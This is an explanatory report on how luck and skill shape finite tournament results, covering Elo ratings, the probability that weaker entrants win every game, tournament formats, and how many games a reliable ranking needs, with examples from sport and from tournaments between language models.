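# Luck and skill in finite tournaments: how often a weaker agent wins every game, and how many games a ranking needs

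## What a tournament record measures

A tournament is a series of games whose results an organiser uses to rank the entrants. Chess federations and sports leagues have long run them, programmers use them to test chess engines, and AI researchers now use them to compare language models. This report uses "agent" for any entrant, whether a person, team, game program or language model. The ranking is an estimate, because a stronger agent does not always win, so a short series of games can put two agents in the wrong order.

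An agent that wins all seven of its games may be much stronger than any of its opponents. It may also be no better than they are and have been lucky, since an agent with an even chance in every game wins seven in a row about once in 128 attempts. Or the opponents may have been so weak that almost any agent would have beaten them. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of the game, the opponents, how they were selected, and how many other agents were trying for the same record.

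### Strength, games and records

A game is one play with one result. A match is a set of games between the same two agents, such as a best-of-three. Much of the literature uses "match" for both, so a reported number of matches may be a number of single games.

Strength is the fixed ability that sets an agent's chance of winning against each opponent under stated rules. Nobody observes it directly. *The efficacy of tournament designs* (Sziklai, Biró and Csató, 2021) models game results as noisy, so the stronger player sometimes loses, but its chance of winning rises with the gap in ability. The win probability, p, is the share of games an agent would win against a given opponent in the long run. The upset probability, q, is the chance that the weaker of two agents wins a single game. Without draws, q equals 1 − p, where p is the stronger agent's win probability.

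The definition includes "under stated rules" because an agent can be strong at one game and weak at another. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) entered largely the same language models in chess and two-player poker. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first at chess but eighth of ten at poker, where it lost money overall. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came fourth at chess and won the poker clearly. The word "fixed" is an idealisation, because people learn and tire, and in the poker each model could read every earlier hand of a 100-hand session, so its play could change as it learned about its opponent.

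An agent's record is perfect if it won every game and unbeaten if it lost none. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), language models each played 30 games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 at its medium reasoning setting. At its low setting it won 27 and drew three, so that record was unbeaten but not perfect.

### The Elo scale

The usual way to express a gap in strength is the scale that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. If one agent's rating is d points above its opponent's, then

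expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a gap of 70 points, −70/400 is −0.175, 10 to that power is about 0.668, and 1/1.668 is about 0.60. The same formula underlies the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every agent in a field a single strength number.

| Elo difference (d) | Expected score of the stronger agent | Points it can expect from seven games |
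|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51% | 3.6 |
| 35 | 55% | 3.9 |
| 70 | 60% | 4.2 |
| 100 | 64% | 4.5 |
| 191 | 75% | 5.3 |
| 400 | 91% | 6.4 |

Berg explains in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* that a gap of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. Berg also found, in about 2.1 million games between strong human players, that playing White, and so moving first, was worth about 35 points. Between equal players, this advantage raises White's expected score from 50% to about 55%.

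An expected score equals the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw, so it is a win probability only where there are no draws. An agent with an expected score of 75% might win three games in four and lose the rest, or win half and draw half. Expected score and win probability differ widely in top-level chess, where many games are drawn. Berg found that equally rated humans drew between 35% and 55% of their games, and equally rated engines between 46% and 84%, with more draws at higher ratings. Where 84% of games are drawn, each of two equal engines wins only 8% of them, so an engine very rarely wins every game but often finishes unbeaten.

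Rating differences are meaningful only within one pool of agents. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues gave o3 a chess rating of 1009 on a scale where their weakest model is zero. Kolasani and colleagues rated o3 at its low setting at about 758 on a scale tied to chess.com ratings. The difference between these two ratings doesn't measure a difference in skill, because the scales are different.

### Three sources of luck

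Results stray from strength because of chance in the game, randomness in the agent and the draw of opponents.

Cards, dice and random maps are the obvious cases of chance in the game. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2017), in *Measuring Skill and Chance in Games*, compared the role of chance across games by rating all the players in large databases and measuring how widely the ratings spread. A player one standard deviation better than the opponent had an expected score of 67% in chess and 50.9% in online two-player poker, where each contest ran until one player held all the chips. They calculated that such a player needs five games of chess, or 1,405 of poker, for a better than 75% chance of winning more than half of them.

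Part of that contrast comes from the data, because the median poker player appeared in a single contest and a rating cannot move far from its starting value in one game. Among players with at least 100 games, the expected scores were 74.7% for chess and 54.4% for poker, and the required numbers of games were three and 59. The gap is still wide, so seven wins at poker are much weaker evidence of skill than seven at chess. The contrast remained in the later published study, for which Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020) gives a spread of over 170 rating points for chess and at most 30 for poker. The measure also depends on who plays, so even chess would look like a game of pure chance in a field of equally strong players.

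Starting positions and roles are a less obvious source of the same luck. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 2,424 games between language models of Dark Hex, a board game where players cannot see each other's stones. The first mover won 61.6% of them. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had one model play all eight seats in Werewolf, where villagers try to identify the secret killers among them. The villagers won 73% of games under the standard rules and 57% under rules adjusted for balance. A model that happens to draw villager roles will win games for reasons that have little to do with its skill.

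Chess has no dice, but an agent's choice of moves may itself be partly random. A language model produces text by drawing each next word or word fragment from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software tasks. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes the output deterministic, did not remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers batch requests still change the output slightly. Two runs typically began to differ within the first few per cent of the text and then followed different strategies.

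Those differences are averages over 500 tasks, but a game is more like a single task, and results on single tasks vary far more between runs. One agent in the study solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so the outcome varied between attempts on more than a third of the tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-claim task and 0.10 on another. Similarly, a model that wins a chess game may well lose when it plays again from the same position.

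An agent's record depends on which opponents it draws. It may meet weaker opponents than another agent does, or opponents it happens to play well against, which no single strength number captures. In the Game Arena poker, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which finished two places higher. In games with many players, the result also depends on who else is playing. In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), language models voted one another out of a game modelled on the television show *Survivor*. In the final vote, models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to back a finalist from their own developer than one from another developer, so an agent had a better chance of winning when more of the voters came from its own developer.

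### Knockout, round robin and Swiss

In a knockout, the loser of each match leaves and the winners play on until one remains. A field of 128 agents needs seven rounds and 127 matches. If each match is one game and draws do not count, the winner always finishes with seven wins out of seven, however weak or strong it is.

In a round robin, every agent plays every other agent. With n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairings, so eight agents make 28 pairings and each agent has seven opponents. A round robin can end without any agent having a perfect record.

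In a Swiss tournament, the organiser fixes the number of rounds in advance, and no agent is eliminated. In each round, the organiser pairs agents that have similar scores and have not yet played each other. An agent that keeps winning meets others that have also been winning, so a 7–0 record usually includes wins over some strong opponents.

Some of these formats are more informative than others for the same number of games. Sziklai and colleagues simulated tournaments of 32 players whose true order they knew, and the Swiss came closest to recovering that order among formats of the same length. A knockout's main merits are that it is short and exciting. Google launched Game Arena, its platform for games between AI models, in August 2025 with an exhibition knockout among eight models. It planned to base the official ranking on a round robin with over a hundred games for every pair, according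 to its *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*.

### Better than chance, better than its opponents, or best in the field

People use a tournament record to support three different claims, and these need different amounts of evidence.

The weakest claim a tournament record can support is that the agent is better than chance. The chance win rate depends on the game. It is 50% in a two-player game without draws, but each Agent Island game has seven players and one winner, so an average player wins one game in seven, or 14%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 Agent Island games, or 45%. That would be a losing record in a two-player game, but here it is about three times the chance rate and put the model first.

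Chance can also mean an opponent that plays at random, which a strong agent should beat easily but a weak agent may not. Among the models that Kolasani and colleagues tested, those without special training in reasoning won an average of 0.7% of their games against the random mover, mostly because they failed to return a legal move in the required form. The o3 model at its low setting never lost to the random mover, but its rating from games against a chess engine was about 758, only slightly above an average player's and far below a master's. Beating a random mover 30 times therefore shows that a model can play chess but gives little evidence of how well it plays.

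A stronger claim is that the agent is better than its opponents, meaning that its probability of beating them exceeds one half. Seven wins against one opponent are direct evidence about that pairing. If the wins came against seven different opponents, the agent played only one game against each, so the record is some evidence about the group but almost none about any one member.

The claim that the winner is the best agent in the field is the broadest, because it covers agents that the winner never met. The review *Tournament design* (2024) describes early research on the subject as mainly concerned with the probability that the best player wins under a given format. The claim also depends on how "best" is defined. In the Game Arena poker, GPT-5.2 won more than half its matches against every opponent, so any sensible definition puts it first. Grok 4, from xAI, came third by money won because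 of large wins over weak players. It had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings, so a ranking by pairings won would have put it lower.

### Why AI evaluators run tournaments, and why the games are few

The standard test of a language model is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which becomes less useful over time. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a test saturated when the leading models score near its observed ceiling and their scores no longer differ by more than the measurement error. Nearly half of the 60 language-model tests they examined were saturated, older ones more often. Questions also leak into training data, so a good score may reflect memory.

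Games ease both problems. The opponents improve along with the models, so a new model can always beat the current leader, and each game produces positions that no one could have put in a training set beforehand. However, *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) points out that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, agents that approach optimal play can no longer outscore one another. A tournament among such agents would then rank them by luck.

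Ranking language models by tournament takes a lot of computing, because a model may generate pages of reasoning for every move. The number of pairs in a round robin also grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, from 45 pairs for ten agents to 741 for 39. Plomecka and colleagues spent $1.438 million on 147,015 plays of ten games among 39 models, even though their schedule cut back on pairs whose order already looked clear. Playing every scheduled pair up to its limit would have cost $3.807 million. Each 100-hand poker session cost about $35.51, and poker accounted for 72.5% of the budget.

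Evaluators therefore limit the number of entrants or games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues restricted their field so that each pair could play enough games, and settled on 40 per pair for chess. Murphy withdrew some models because of poor results, unreliable service or excessive computing cost, and a few models in the final table had played very few games. GPT-5.4 Pro had played one, and the 95% interval for its skill ran from 0.02 to 3.35, which includes the estimates for both the last-placed model (0.14) and the second-placed model (3.10).

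## How often a weaker agent wins every game

An agent's chance of winning every game depends on its probability of winning each one and on how many it plays. The simplest case is an agent chosen before the first game. The chance that at least one agent in the field wins every game is higher, because any of the entrants could do it.

### Equal opponents

Suppose a weaker agent has the same upset probability q against every opponent, and the result of one game does not affect any other. It wins its first game in a share q of all tournaments. In a share q of those it also wins the second game, so it wins both in q × q of all tournaments. Each further game multiplies the chance by q again, so

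chance of winning all n games = q^n

An agent with a 40% chance of winning each game wins all seven games of a tournament with probability 0.4^7, about 0.16%, or one tournament in 610.

| Chance in each game (q) | 3 games | 5 games | 7 games | 12 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% (1 in 8) | 3.1% (1 in 32) | 0.78% (1 in 128) | 0.024% (1 in 4,096) |
| 0.45 | 9.1% (1 in 11) | 1.8% (1 in 54) | 0.37% (1 in 268) | 0.0069% (1 in 14,500) |
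| 0.4 | 6.4% (1 in 16) | 1.0% (1 in 98) | 0.16% (1 in 610) | 0.0017% (1 in 59,600) |
| 0.3 | 2.7% (1 in 37) | 0.24% (1 in 412) | 0.022% (1 in 4,570) | 0.00005% (1 in 1.9 million) |

Over three games, an agent with q = 0.4 is about half as likely to win them all as an agent equal to its opponents. Over 12 games, it is about a fifteenth as likely.

Values of q between 0.4 and 0.45 are common in professional sport. In *Randomness in Competitions*, Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues (2012) went through about 163,000 major-league baseball games in date order and found that the team lower in the standings on the day won 44% of them. Early in a season the standings are a poor guide to strength, so the weaker team probably wins somewhat less often than that. A simulated league with q = 0.41 best matched the real distribution of win percentages.

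The power rule also applies to strong agents. An agent that wins 90% of its games wins seven in a row only 48% of the time. An agent needs a win probability of about 91% for a 7–0 record to be more likely than not, and about 94% for a 12–0 record.

If each round is a match of several games, the chance of winning the match replaces q. In an online analysis of tennis results, Marrow derives the chance of winning a best-of-three match as p²(3 − 2p), where p is the chance of winning each part. An agent that wins 40% of single games therefore wins about 35% of best-of-three matches. Its chance of winning seven such matches in a row is about one in 1,490, compared with one in 610 for seven single games.

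### Unequal opponents

Using a single q for every opponent is a simplification. When the opponents differ, the same reasoning gives the chance of a perfect record as the product of the agent's win probabilities against each opponent.

An agent whose chances against seven opponents are 90%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 30% has a 1.8% chance of beating them all, which is the product of those chances. Using the average chance of 60% for every game gives 0.6^7, or 2.8%. The average always overestimates the result when the chances differ, because the hard games lower the product by more than the easy ones raise it. The hardest opponents therefore matter most. Replacing the 30% opponent with another 90% one would triple the chance of a perfect record, while turning the 90% opponent into a certain win would raise it by only a ninth.

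Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win?*, used betting odds to estimate the strength of teams in four North American leagues. The strongest American football team in their ten seasons of data was the 2007 New England Patriots, who at their peak had about an 87% chance of beating an average team at a neutral venue. A team with that chance in each of 16 games would win them all about 11% of the time. The Patriots won all 16 games of the regular season and then lost the championship game.

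### Weaker than the best, stronger than the rest

The table shows that an agent weaker than all its opponents almost never finishes 7–0. But people who doubt a tournament winner usually want to know whether any other agent in the field was better. The table's figures don't apply to the second-best agent, which is weaker than only one of its opponents.

In an example round robin, eight agents each play one another once, with no draws. The best agent wins 95% of its games against the lower six and 55% against the second-best. The second-best agent wins 90% of its games against the lower six and 45% against the best.

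| Agent | Against the lower six | Against the other top agent | Chance of finishing 7–0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.95^6 = 0.735 | 0.55 | 40% |
| Second | 0.90^6 = 0.531 | 0.45 | 24% |

The second agent thus finishes with a perfect record in almost a quarter of tournaments, compared with two-fifths for the best agent. Only one of the second agent's seven wins has to be an upset, because it is the underdog only against the best agent, which it has a 45% chance of beating. Applying that 45% to all seven games would give 0.45^7, or 0.37%, which is 64 times too low.

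If the lower six agents are equally strong, each has a 5% chance of beating the best agent, a 10% chance of beating the second best and an even chance in each of its other five games. Its chance of winning all seven is therefore 0.016%, or one tournament in 6,400. A perfect record in this field almost rules out a weak agent, but it does little to show which of the top two is better.

The result is sensitive to the best agent's chance of beating the second-best, and the 55% in the example is lower than the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the other win rates. Against each of the other agents, the best has a 95% chance of winning, or odds of 19 to 1, and the second-best has a 90% chance, or odds of 9 to 1. Under the model, the best would then beat the second-best at odds of 19 to 9, or 68% of the time. With that figure, the best finishes 7–0 in 50% of tournaments, and the second-best still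 does so in 17%. A 55% chance means the second-best does unusually well against the best, perhaps because its style of play works well against that opponent.

### Draws

Draws make perfect records rarer and unbeaten records more common. Each game now has three outcomes, and the two kinds of record need different sums. If an agent wins a share w of its games and draws a share d, then

chance of a perfect record = w^n
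chance of an unbeaten record = (w + d)^n

Suppose a chess program has an expected score of 40% against each opponent. Without draws, it wins 40% of its games, and its chance of finishing seven games unbeaten is 0.16%, as shown in the table. If it draws 40% of its games, it must win 20% and lose 40% to have the same expected score. Its chance of winning all seven then falls to 0.00128%, but its chance of finishing unbeaten rises to 2.8%. With draws, putting the expected score into q^n therefore overstates the chance of seven wins and understates the chance of finishing unbeaten.

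When draws are common, winning every game is much rarer than going unbeaten. An engine that draws 84% of its games and wins 8%, like the top-rated ones in Berg's data, wins all seven games in a seven-game tournament about once in 48 million attempts, but goes unbeaten 56% of the time.

Some organisers replay drawn games until one side wins. The chance of winning a round is then w/(1 − d), the agent's share of the decisive games. For the program that wins 20% of its games and loses 40%, this is one third, and its chance of winning seven rounds is one in 2,187. The chance of such a record therefore depends on the rule for draws.

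These formulas are simple because they describe only one agent. The best score in a field is much harder to calculate. Malinovsky (2022), in *On the distribution of winners' scores in a round-robin tournament*, studied round robins with wins, draws and losses, and concluded that an exact distribution of the top scores that holds for any number of players seems impossible to obtain. The paper instead gives the limiting distribution of those scores as the number of players grows.

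### When one cause affects several games

Multiplying the chances is correct only if the games are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances in the others. Independence is often a reasonable approximation in sport. According to *An analysis of ten years of Grand Slam tennis data*, any tendency for a player who has just won a point, game or set to do better in the next one appears to be small in large data sets.

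However, an agent's strength may differ from one tournament to the next, with the same cause affecting all its games in a tournament. A person may be ill for the whole event. A language model may have a prompt that suits the game badly, or run on a server that cuts off its answers. Many models in *LLM CHESS* lost games because they failed to return legal moves in the required form, and this failure can also recur in game after game.

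Suppose an agent has good days and bad days, equally often, and plays the whole tournament in one day. It wins 60% of its games on a good day and 20% on a bad one, so it wins 40% in the long run. The chance that it wins seven out of seven is the average of the two daily chances:

½ × 0.6^7 + ½ × 0.2^7 = ½ × 2.80% + ½ × 0.001% = 1.4%

That is between eight and nine times the 0.16% for an agent with a constant 40% chance of winning each game. Good days add far more perfect records than bad days remove, because the constant agent has so few to begin with.

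Going through the games in order gives the same result. The agent has a 40% chance of winning its first game. If it wins, it is more likely to be having a good day, so its chance in the second game is 50%. After two wins, its chance in the third is 56%, and with each further win the chance climbs towards 60%. The power rule uses 40% for every game.

How much this matters depends on how widely the agent's strength varies and on the number of games. All four agents below win 40% of their games in the long run.

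| How the chance varies between tournaments | 3 games | 7 games | 12 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 40% | 6.4% | 0.16% | 0.0017% |
| 45% or 35%, equally often | 6.7% | 0.22% | 0.0036% |
| 60% or 20%, equally often | 11.2% | 1.4% | 0.11% |
| 100% in one tournament in ten, otherwise 33.3% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The second row is close to what happens in basketball. Lopez and colleagues estimated that a team's strength typically changes enough from week to week to shift its chance of winning an even game by about four percentage points. Variation of that size raises the chance of seven straight wins by about a third, which is a small effect compared with that of the uncertainty about q.

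In the last row, one tournament in ten has opponents who all share a weakness that the agent happens to exploit, so it wins every game. Adding games of the same kind barely lowers its chance of a perfect record, which stays at about 10%. In the extreme case, two programs that each always choose the same move in the same position play seven identical games from one starting position. If the weaker program has a 40% chance of being the one this position favours, it has a 40% chance of winning 7–0.

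Variation in a team's chance of winning produces extra perfect records only if its causes persist from one game to the next. Baseball teams rotate their starting pitchers, and Lopez and colleagues suggest that this explains why baseball odds shift so much from game to game. If a team tossed a coin before each game to choose between a pitcher with whom it wins 50% of games and one with whom it wins 30%, its chance of winning seven in a row would be 0.4^7, the same as for a team whose chance is always 40%.

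### The One Point Slam

The One Point Slam, a tennis knockout held in Melbourne in January 2026, gave weaker players an unusually good chance of winning because every match was a single point. It took place in the week before the Australian Open, and the winner received one million Australian dollars. West, in *AO 1 Point Slam*, lists 48 players: 24 professionals from the men's and women's tours, eight amateurs who had won state championships, eight qualifiers and eight invited players, some of them celebrities. Sixteen seeded professionals skipped the first round, so they needed to win five points to take the title, while everyone else needed six.

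Jordan Smith, an amateur, won the tournament (Associated Press, *Underdog millionaire as local amateur beats Sinner*, 2026). *One Point Slam* (Gehl, 2026) lists the six opponents in order. The first was Bailey Smith, a professional Australian rules footballer and amateur tennis player. The other five were tennis professionals: Laura Pigossi, Jannik Sinner, Amanda Anisimova, Pedro Martinez and Joanna Garland. Sinner was the reigning Australian Open champion and ranked second in the world. Garland, ranked 117th among women, hit a backhand wide on the third stroke of the final.

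Smith would have had very little chance against most of these players in a full match. *The One-Point Slam*, written by the mathematician Yates before the event, explained that a single point gives the weaker player the best chance, because each extra point gives the better player more opportunity to use their advantage. Ordinary tennis scoring magnifies small differences. *Game, Set, Match* (Peña, Das and Wu, 2026) calculates how the chance of winning a point becomes the chance of winning a game, a set and a match, assuming that points are independent and that each player's chance on serve stays constant. In a simpler version, where the chance is the same whoever serves, a player who wins 45% of points wins about 38% of games, 18% of sets, 9% of best-of-three matches and below 5% of best-of-five matches.

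The rules also changed the chance of winning each point. Amateurs had the usual two serves but professionals only one, according to TNT Sports' *One Point Slam to return at 2027 Australian Open* (2026). Sinner served into the net and was out. Of the 47 matches, five ended on a single fault, only four ended with a winning shot or an ace, and errors decided the other 38, according to Robicia Tennis's point-by-point account, *Jordan Smith stuns the tennis world as he takes the million dollars*. This suited Smith, who told reporters he planned to keep returning the ball and hope his opponent missed, according to The Independent's *Australian amateur beats Jannik Sinner en route to AU$1m prize* (2026).

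Smith was also a much better player than the word "amateur" might suggest. Tennis Australia's *Jordan Smith* lists two national junior singles titles, and Robicia Tennis gives a past world ranking of 1,141. Smith's true chance of winning each point is unknown, but suppose it was 90% against the footballer and 40% against each of the five professionals. By the product rule, the chance of winning all six points was then 0.9 × 0.4^5, or about 0.9%. With a 30% chance against each professional, it was 0.2%, and with a 50% chance, 2.8%.

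The favourites were also unlikely to win. A seeded player with a 60% chance of winning each point would have won the event only 8% of the time, and one with a 70% chance 17% of the time. On these assumptions, a player who wins 60% of points against anyone in the field was only about eight times as likely to win the event as an amateur who wins 40% against professionals.

Smith won all six of his points in the knockout but lost another point that night. Briscomb, in *Aussie amateur beats AO champ for $1M. payday in 1 Point Slam*, reports that Smith and Alex Reverente, the last two amateurs in the draw, also played a single point for a car, and Reverente won. That point did not count towards the knockout.

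## How the format and the size of the field produce unbeaten winners

How often somebody in the field wins every game depends on the format, the number of entrants and how unequal they are.

### From one agent to the whole field

If eight equally strong agents play a round robin without draws, each has a 1 in 128 chance of winning all seven of its games. Two agents cannot both do it, because they play each other, so the chance that one of the eight does is the sum of their chances, 8/128 or 6.25%.

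An unequal field produces perfect records far more often. In the earlier example with two strong agents and six weaker ones, the best agent finished 7–0 in 40% of tournaments, the second-best in 24%, and the other six together in about 0.1%. In total, about 64% of those tournaments had an unbeaten winner.

When the agents never play each other, several can finish unbeaten, so the chance of at least one perfect record is not the sum of their individual chances. Suppose 100 agents each play seven games against outsiders of equal strength. The chance that none finishes 7–0 is (127/128)^100, or 46%, so at least one does 54% of the time. The same calculation applies when one developer tries out 100 versions of an agent.

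Like a knockout, a Swiss tournament without draws can guarantee a perfect record. In each round the agents with perfect records play one another and half of them lose, so a field of 128 has 64 unbeaten agents after one round, 32 after two, and one after seven. With 1,024 entrants and seven rounds, eight agents finish 7–0.

| Equal agents, no draws | Games needed for a perfect record | Chance that somebody has one |
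|---|---|---|
| Round robin of 16 | 15 | 0.05% |
| Round robin of 8 | 7 | 6.25% |
| 100 agents playing outsiders | 7 | 54% |
| Swiss with 128 agents | 7 | 100% |
| Knockout with 128 agents | 7 | 100% |

In a double knockout, an agent is out after its second loss. In the final, the only unbeaten agent plays the last agent with one loss, which must beat it twice to win the tournament. If the two are equally strong, the winner is unbeaten half the time and has one loss otherwise.

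### How much a knockout favours strong agents

Ben-Naim and colleagues use a simple model to work out how strong the unbeaten winner of a knockout tends to be. The agents have a fixed order of strength, and in every game the weaker of the two wins with the same upset probability q, however large the gap between them. The best agent therefore has the same chance against the second-best as against the weakest.

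With 16 agents, the winner needs four wins. If q is 0.4, the best agent has a 60% chance in each game and wins the tournament with probability 0.6^4, or 13%. A weaker agent therefore finishes 4–0 in 87% of tournaments. The weakest agent wins the tournament with probability 0.4^4, or 2.6%.

For the agents in between, the model needs a recursion, a formula that gives the result for a field of 2N agents from the result for N. Let W(N) be the chance that the winner of an N-agent knockout belongs to some top share of the field, such as the top half. In a knockout of 2N agents, the final is between the winners of two N-agent halves. If both finalists belong to the top share, the champion certainly does. If only one does, it is the stronger finalist and wins with probability p = 1 − q. Adding the two cases gives

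W(2N) = W(N)² + 2p × W(N) × (1 − W(N))

which is the same as the published form, 2pW(N) + (1 − 2p)W(N)². For the top half of the field and q = 0.4, the chance starts at 50% for an agent drawn at random and rises to 55%, 60%, 65% and 69% over four rounds. The winner of a 16-agent knockout thus comes from the weaker half of the field about 30% of the time.

Larger fields produce stronger winners on average but make the best agent less likely to win. Each extra round multiplies the chance that the winner comes from a small top share of the field by almost 2p, which is 1.2 here. In a knockout of 1,024 agents, the winner comes from the top 1% about 6% of the time, six times as often as in a random draw. The best agent wins only 0.6% of the time, because it has to win all ten games.

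The weakest agent's chance of winning every game is q^(log2 N), since log2 N is the number of rounds. Ben-Naim and colleagues mistakenly print q^N in one place, but the power of N they give beside it is correct and equals q^(log2 N). For 16 agents and q = 0.4, q^N would give a chance of about one in 2.3 million instead of one in 39.

These figures assume that every remaining agent plays in each round. *Scaling in Tournaments*, by Ben-Naim, Redner and Vazquez, also studies knockouts in which two of the remaining agents are repeatedly picked at random to play one game, and the loser is removed. Weak agents do better under this rule because some survive without playing while others eliminate one another. Free passes to later rounds help whoever receives them in the same way.

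### Why leagues need so many games

In a league, every agent plays every other equally often and the one with the most wins is champion. A perfect record is rare in this format. With 16 agents and q = 0.4, one of them wins all 15 games in only 0.14% of round robins. The champion tends to be a better agent than a knockout winner. Ben-Naim and colleagues compared the two formats for this field and found that the top four agents had a better chance of winning the league than the knockout, while the reverse was true for the other 12.

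Over many games, differences in skill add up faster than luck. In the 16-agent round robin, the best agent wins nine games on average, the second-best 8.8 and the weakest six. Luck gives each total a standard deviation of about 1.9 wins. The weakest agent trails the best by three wins on average, well over one standard deviation, but the second-best trails by only 0.2. If the agents play more games, these average gaps grow in proportion to the number of games, t, while the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √t.

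One model treats each agent's total score as a random walk, which moves by chance at each step, with a steady drift set by the agent's strength. An agent stays in contention as long as its expected deficit is no larger than the typical variation due to chance. In a single round robin of N agents, each agent plays about N games and roughly the top √N stay in contention, which is about four agents out of 16 or ten out of 100.

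Separating the best agent from the second-best takes far more games. Their expected gap per game is proportional to 1/N, so the number of games each agent must play grows as N², and the number for the whole league grows as N³. Doubling the field multiplies the required games by eight. This growth rate leaves out a factor that depends on q. In the 16-agent league with q = 0.4, N³ is 4,096, but the best agent's expected lead over the second-best equals the standard deviation of its own total only after 90 round robins, or 10,800 games.

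Real seasons are much shorter. Ben-Naim and colleagues simulated the four major North American leagues with their actual numbers of teams and games, using upset probabilities measured from past results.

| League | Games per team | Upset probability | Chance that the best team finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 162 | 0.44 | 31% |
| American football | 16 | 0.37 | 30% |
| Ice hockey | 80 | 0.41 | 32% |
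| Basketball | 80 | 0.37 | 45% |

Baseball teams play about ten times as many games as American football teams, but baseball results are so much more random that the best team is no more likely to finish first. Basketball combines a fairly long season with fairly predictable games, and even there the best team finishes first less than half the time.

A short playoff after the league adds luck. The review *Tournament design* describes a simulation of the Czech ice hockey league in which the strongest team won the title 48% of the time without a playoff and 39% with one. This drop was larger when the strongest team was more dominant.

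### Gradual elimination

Many games in a league involve agents that have no realistic chance of finishing first. Ben-Naim and Hengartner's *How to Choose a Champion* proposes removing those agents early. All N agents play a modest number of preliminary games, and the top M then play a long league among themselves. This is a simple form of adaptive scheduling, in which earlier results determine who plays next.

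A smaller M shortens the final league, which takes about M³ games, but lengthens the preliminary round, which must be long enough to ensure that the best agent finishes in the top M. By the random-walk argument, the preliminary round takes about (N/M)² games per agent, or N³/M² in all. The total is lowest when the two stages take about the same number of games, which happens when M grows as N^(3/5). The total then grows as N^(9/5) instead of N³.

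With 100 agents, ignoring the factors that depend on q, each agent would play about 40 preliminary games and 16 would advance. Each stage would need on the order of 4,000 games, compared with a million for the full league. Further preliminary rounds reduce the exponent from 1.8 to 1.42, then 1.25 and 1.15. The exponent approaches 1 as rounds are added, and in that limit the number of games is proportional to the number of agents.

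Ben-Naim and Hengartner simulated the version with one preliminary round for 10, 100 and 1,000 teams, with q = 0.25. The best team won 70% of the time, and the champion was one of the top three in 98% of cases. The best team also won 70% of the time in a full league of N³ games, but even with ten teams the league needed more than ten times as many games.

The 70% figure applies to games with few upsets. At q = 0.4, the best agent has a much smaller advantage per game, and either format would need about eight times as many games to match that result.

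### What longer matches buy

An organiser who wants to keep the knockout can make each match longer. In a best-of-seven match, the first agent to win four games advances. An agent that wins 60% of single games wins 71% of such matches, so its chance of winning a 16-agent knockout rises from 13% to 25%.

| Each match | Best agent wins a match | Best agent wins the knockout | Weakest agent wins the knockout | Most games needed |
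|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | 60% | 13% | 2.6% | 15 |
| Best of 3 | 65% | 18% | 1.5% | 45 |
| Best of 5 | 68% | 22% | 1.0% | 75 |
| Best of 7 | 71% | 25% | 0.7% | 105 |
| Best of 21 | 83% | 46% | 0.09% | 315 |

Longer matches do more to keep the weakest agent from winning a tournament than to ensure that the best agent wins. Going from single games to best-of-seven matches cuts the weakest agent's chance to about a quarter of what it was, but does not quite double the best agent's chance, which is still only one in four.

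How much a longer match helps the better team depends heavily on the sport. Lopez and colleagues estimated the chance that the better of two randomly chosen teams wins a game at a neutral venue. The median was 67% in basketball, 64% in American football, 57% in ice hockey and 56% in baseball. A team with a 67% chance per game wins a best-of-seven match 83% of the time, while one with a 56% chance wins it 63% of the time. In their simulated playoffs, baseball would have needed matches of about 75 games to follow team strength as closely as basketball does with seven.

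Extra games between the same two agents may also improve a ranking less than games against new opponents. Sziklai and colleagues simulated a 32-player knockout and found that playing three games per pairing instead of one reduced the number of pairs ranked in the wrong order by less than 8%. Combining two separate knockouts with different draws into one ranking did better than the three-game version and took a third fewer games.

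### Does the upset probability stay the same?

Ben-Naim and colleagues call using the same upset probability q for every pair a very significant assumption and report that the model fits better when games are close to random. In American college basketball, where the best and worst teams differ greatly, a q of 0.18 best reproduced the tournament results, but the weaker team actually won 28% of games. They attribute the mismatch partly to the small amount of data and to a draw that keeps top teams apart.

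Baseball is an easier test of the assumption. In *Understanding Baseball Team Standings and Streaks*, Sire and Redner (2008) replaced the single q with a Bradley–Terry model, in which a team of strength x beats one of strength y with probability x/(x + y). Strengths spread evenly between 0.435 and 1 reproduced the standings from 1961 to 2005 well. With these strengths, the strongest team beats the weakest 70% of the time, but in a league of 30 teams it beats the second-strongest only about 50.5% of the time.

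The upset probability therefore ranges from 0.30 to almost 0.50, depending on the pair. When strengths are this close together, using the fixed model with q = 0.4 instead changes the results little. Averaged over all opponents, the strongest team wins about 59% of its games and the weakest about 39%, compared with 60% and 40% in the fixed model. In a 16-team knockout with a random draw, their chances of winning the tournament would be roughly 12% and 2%, compared with 13% and 2.6%.

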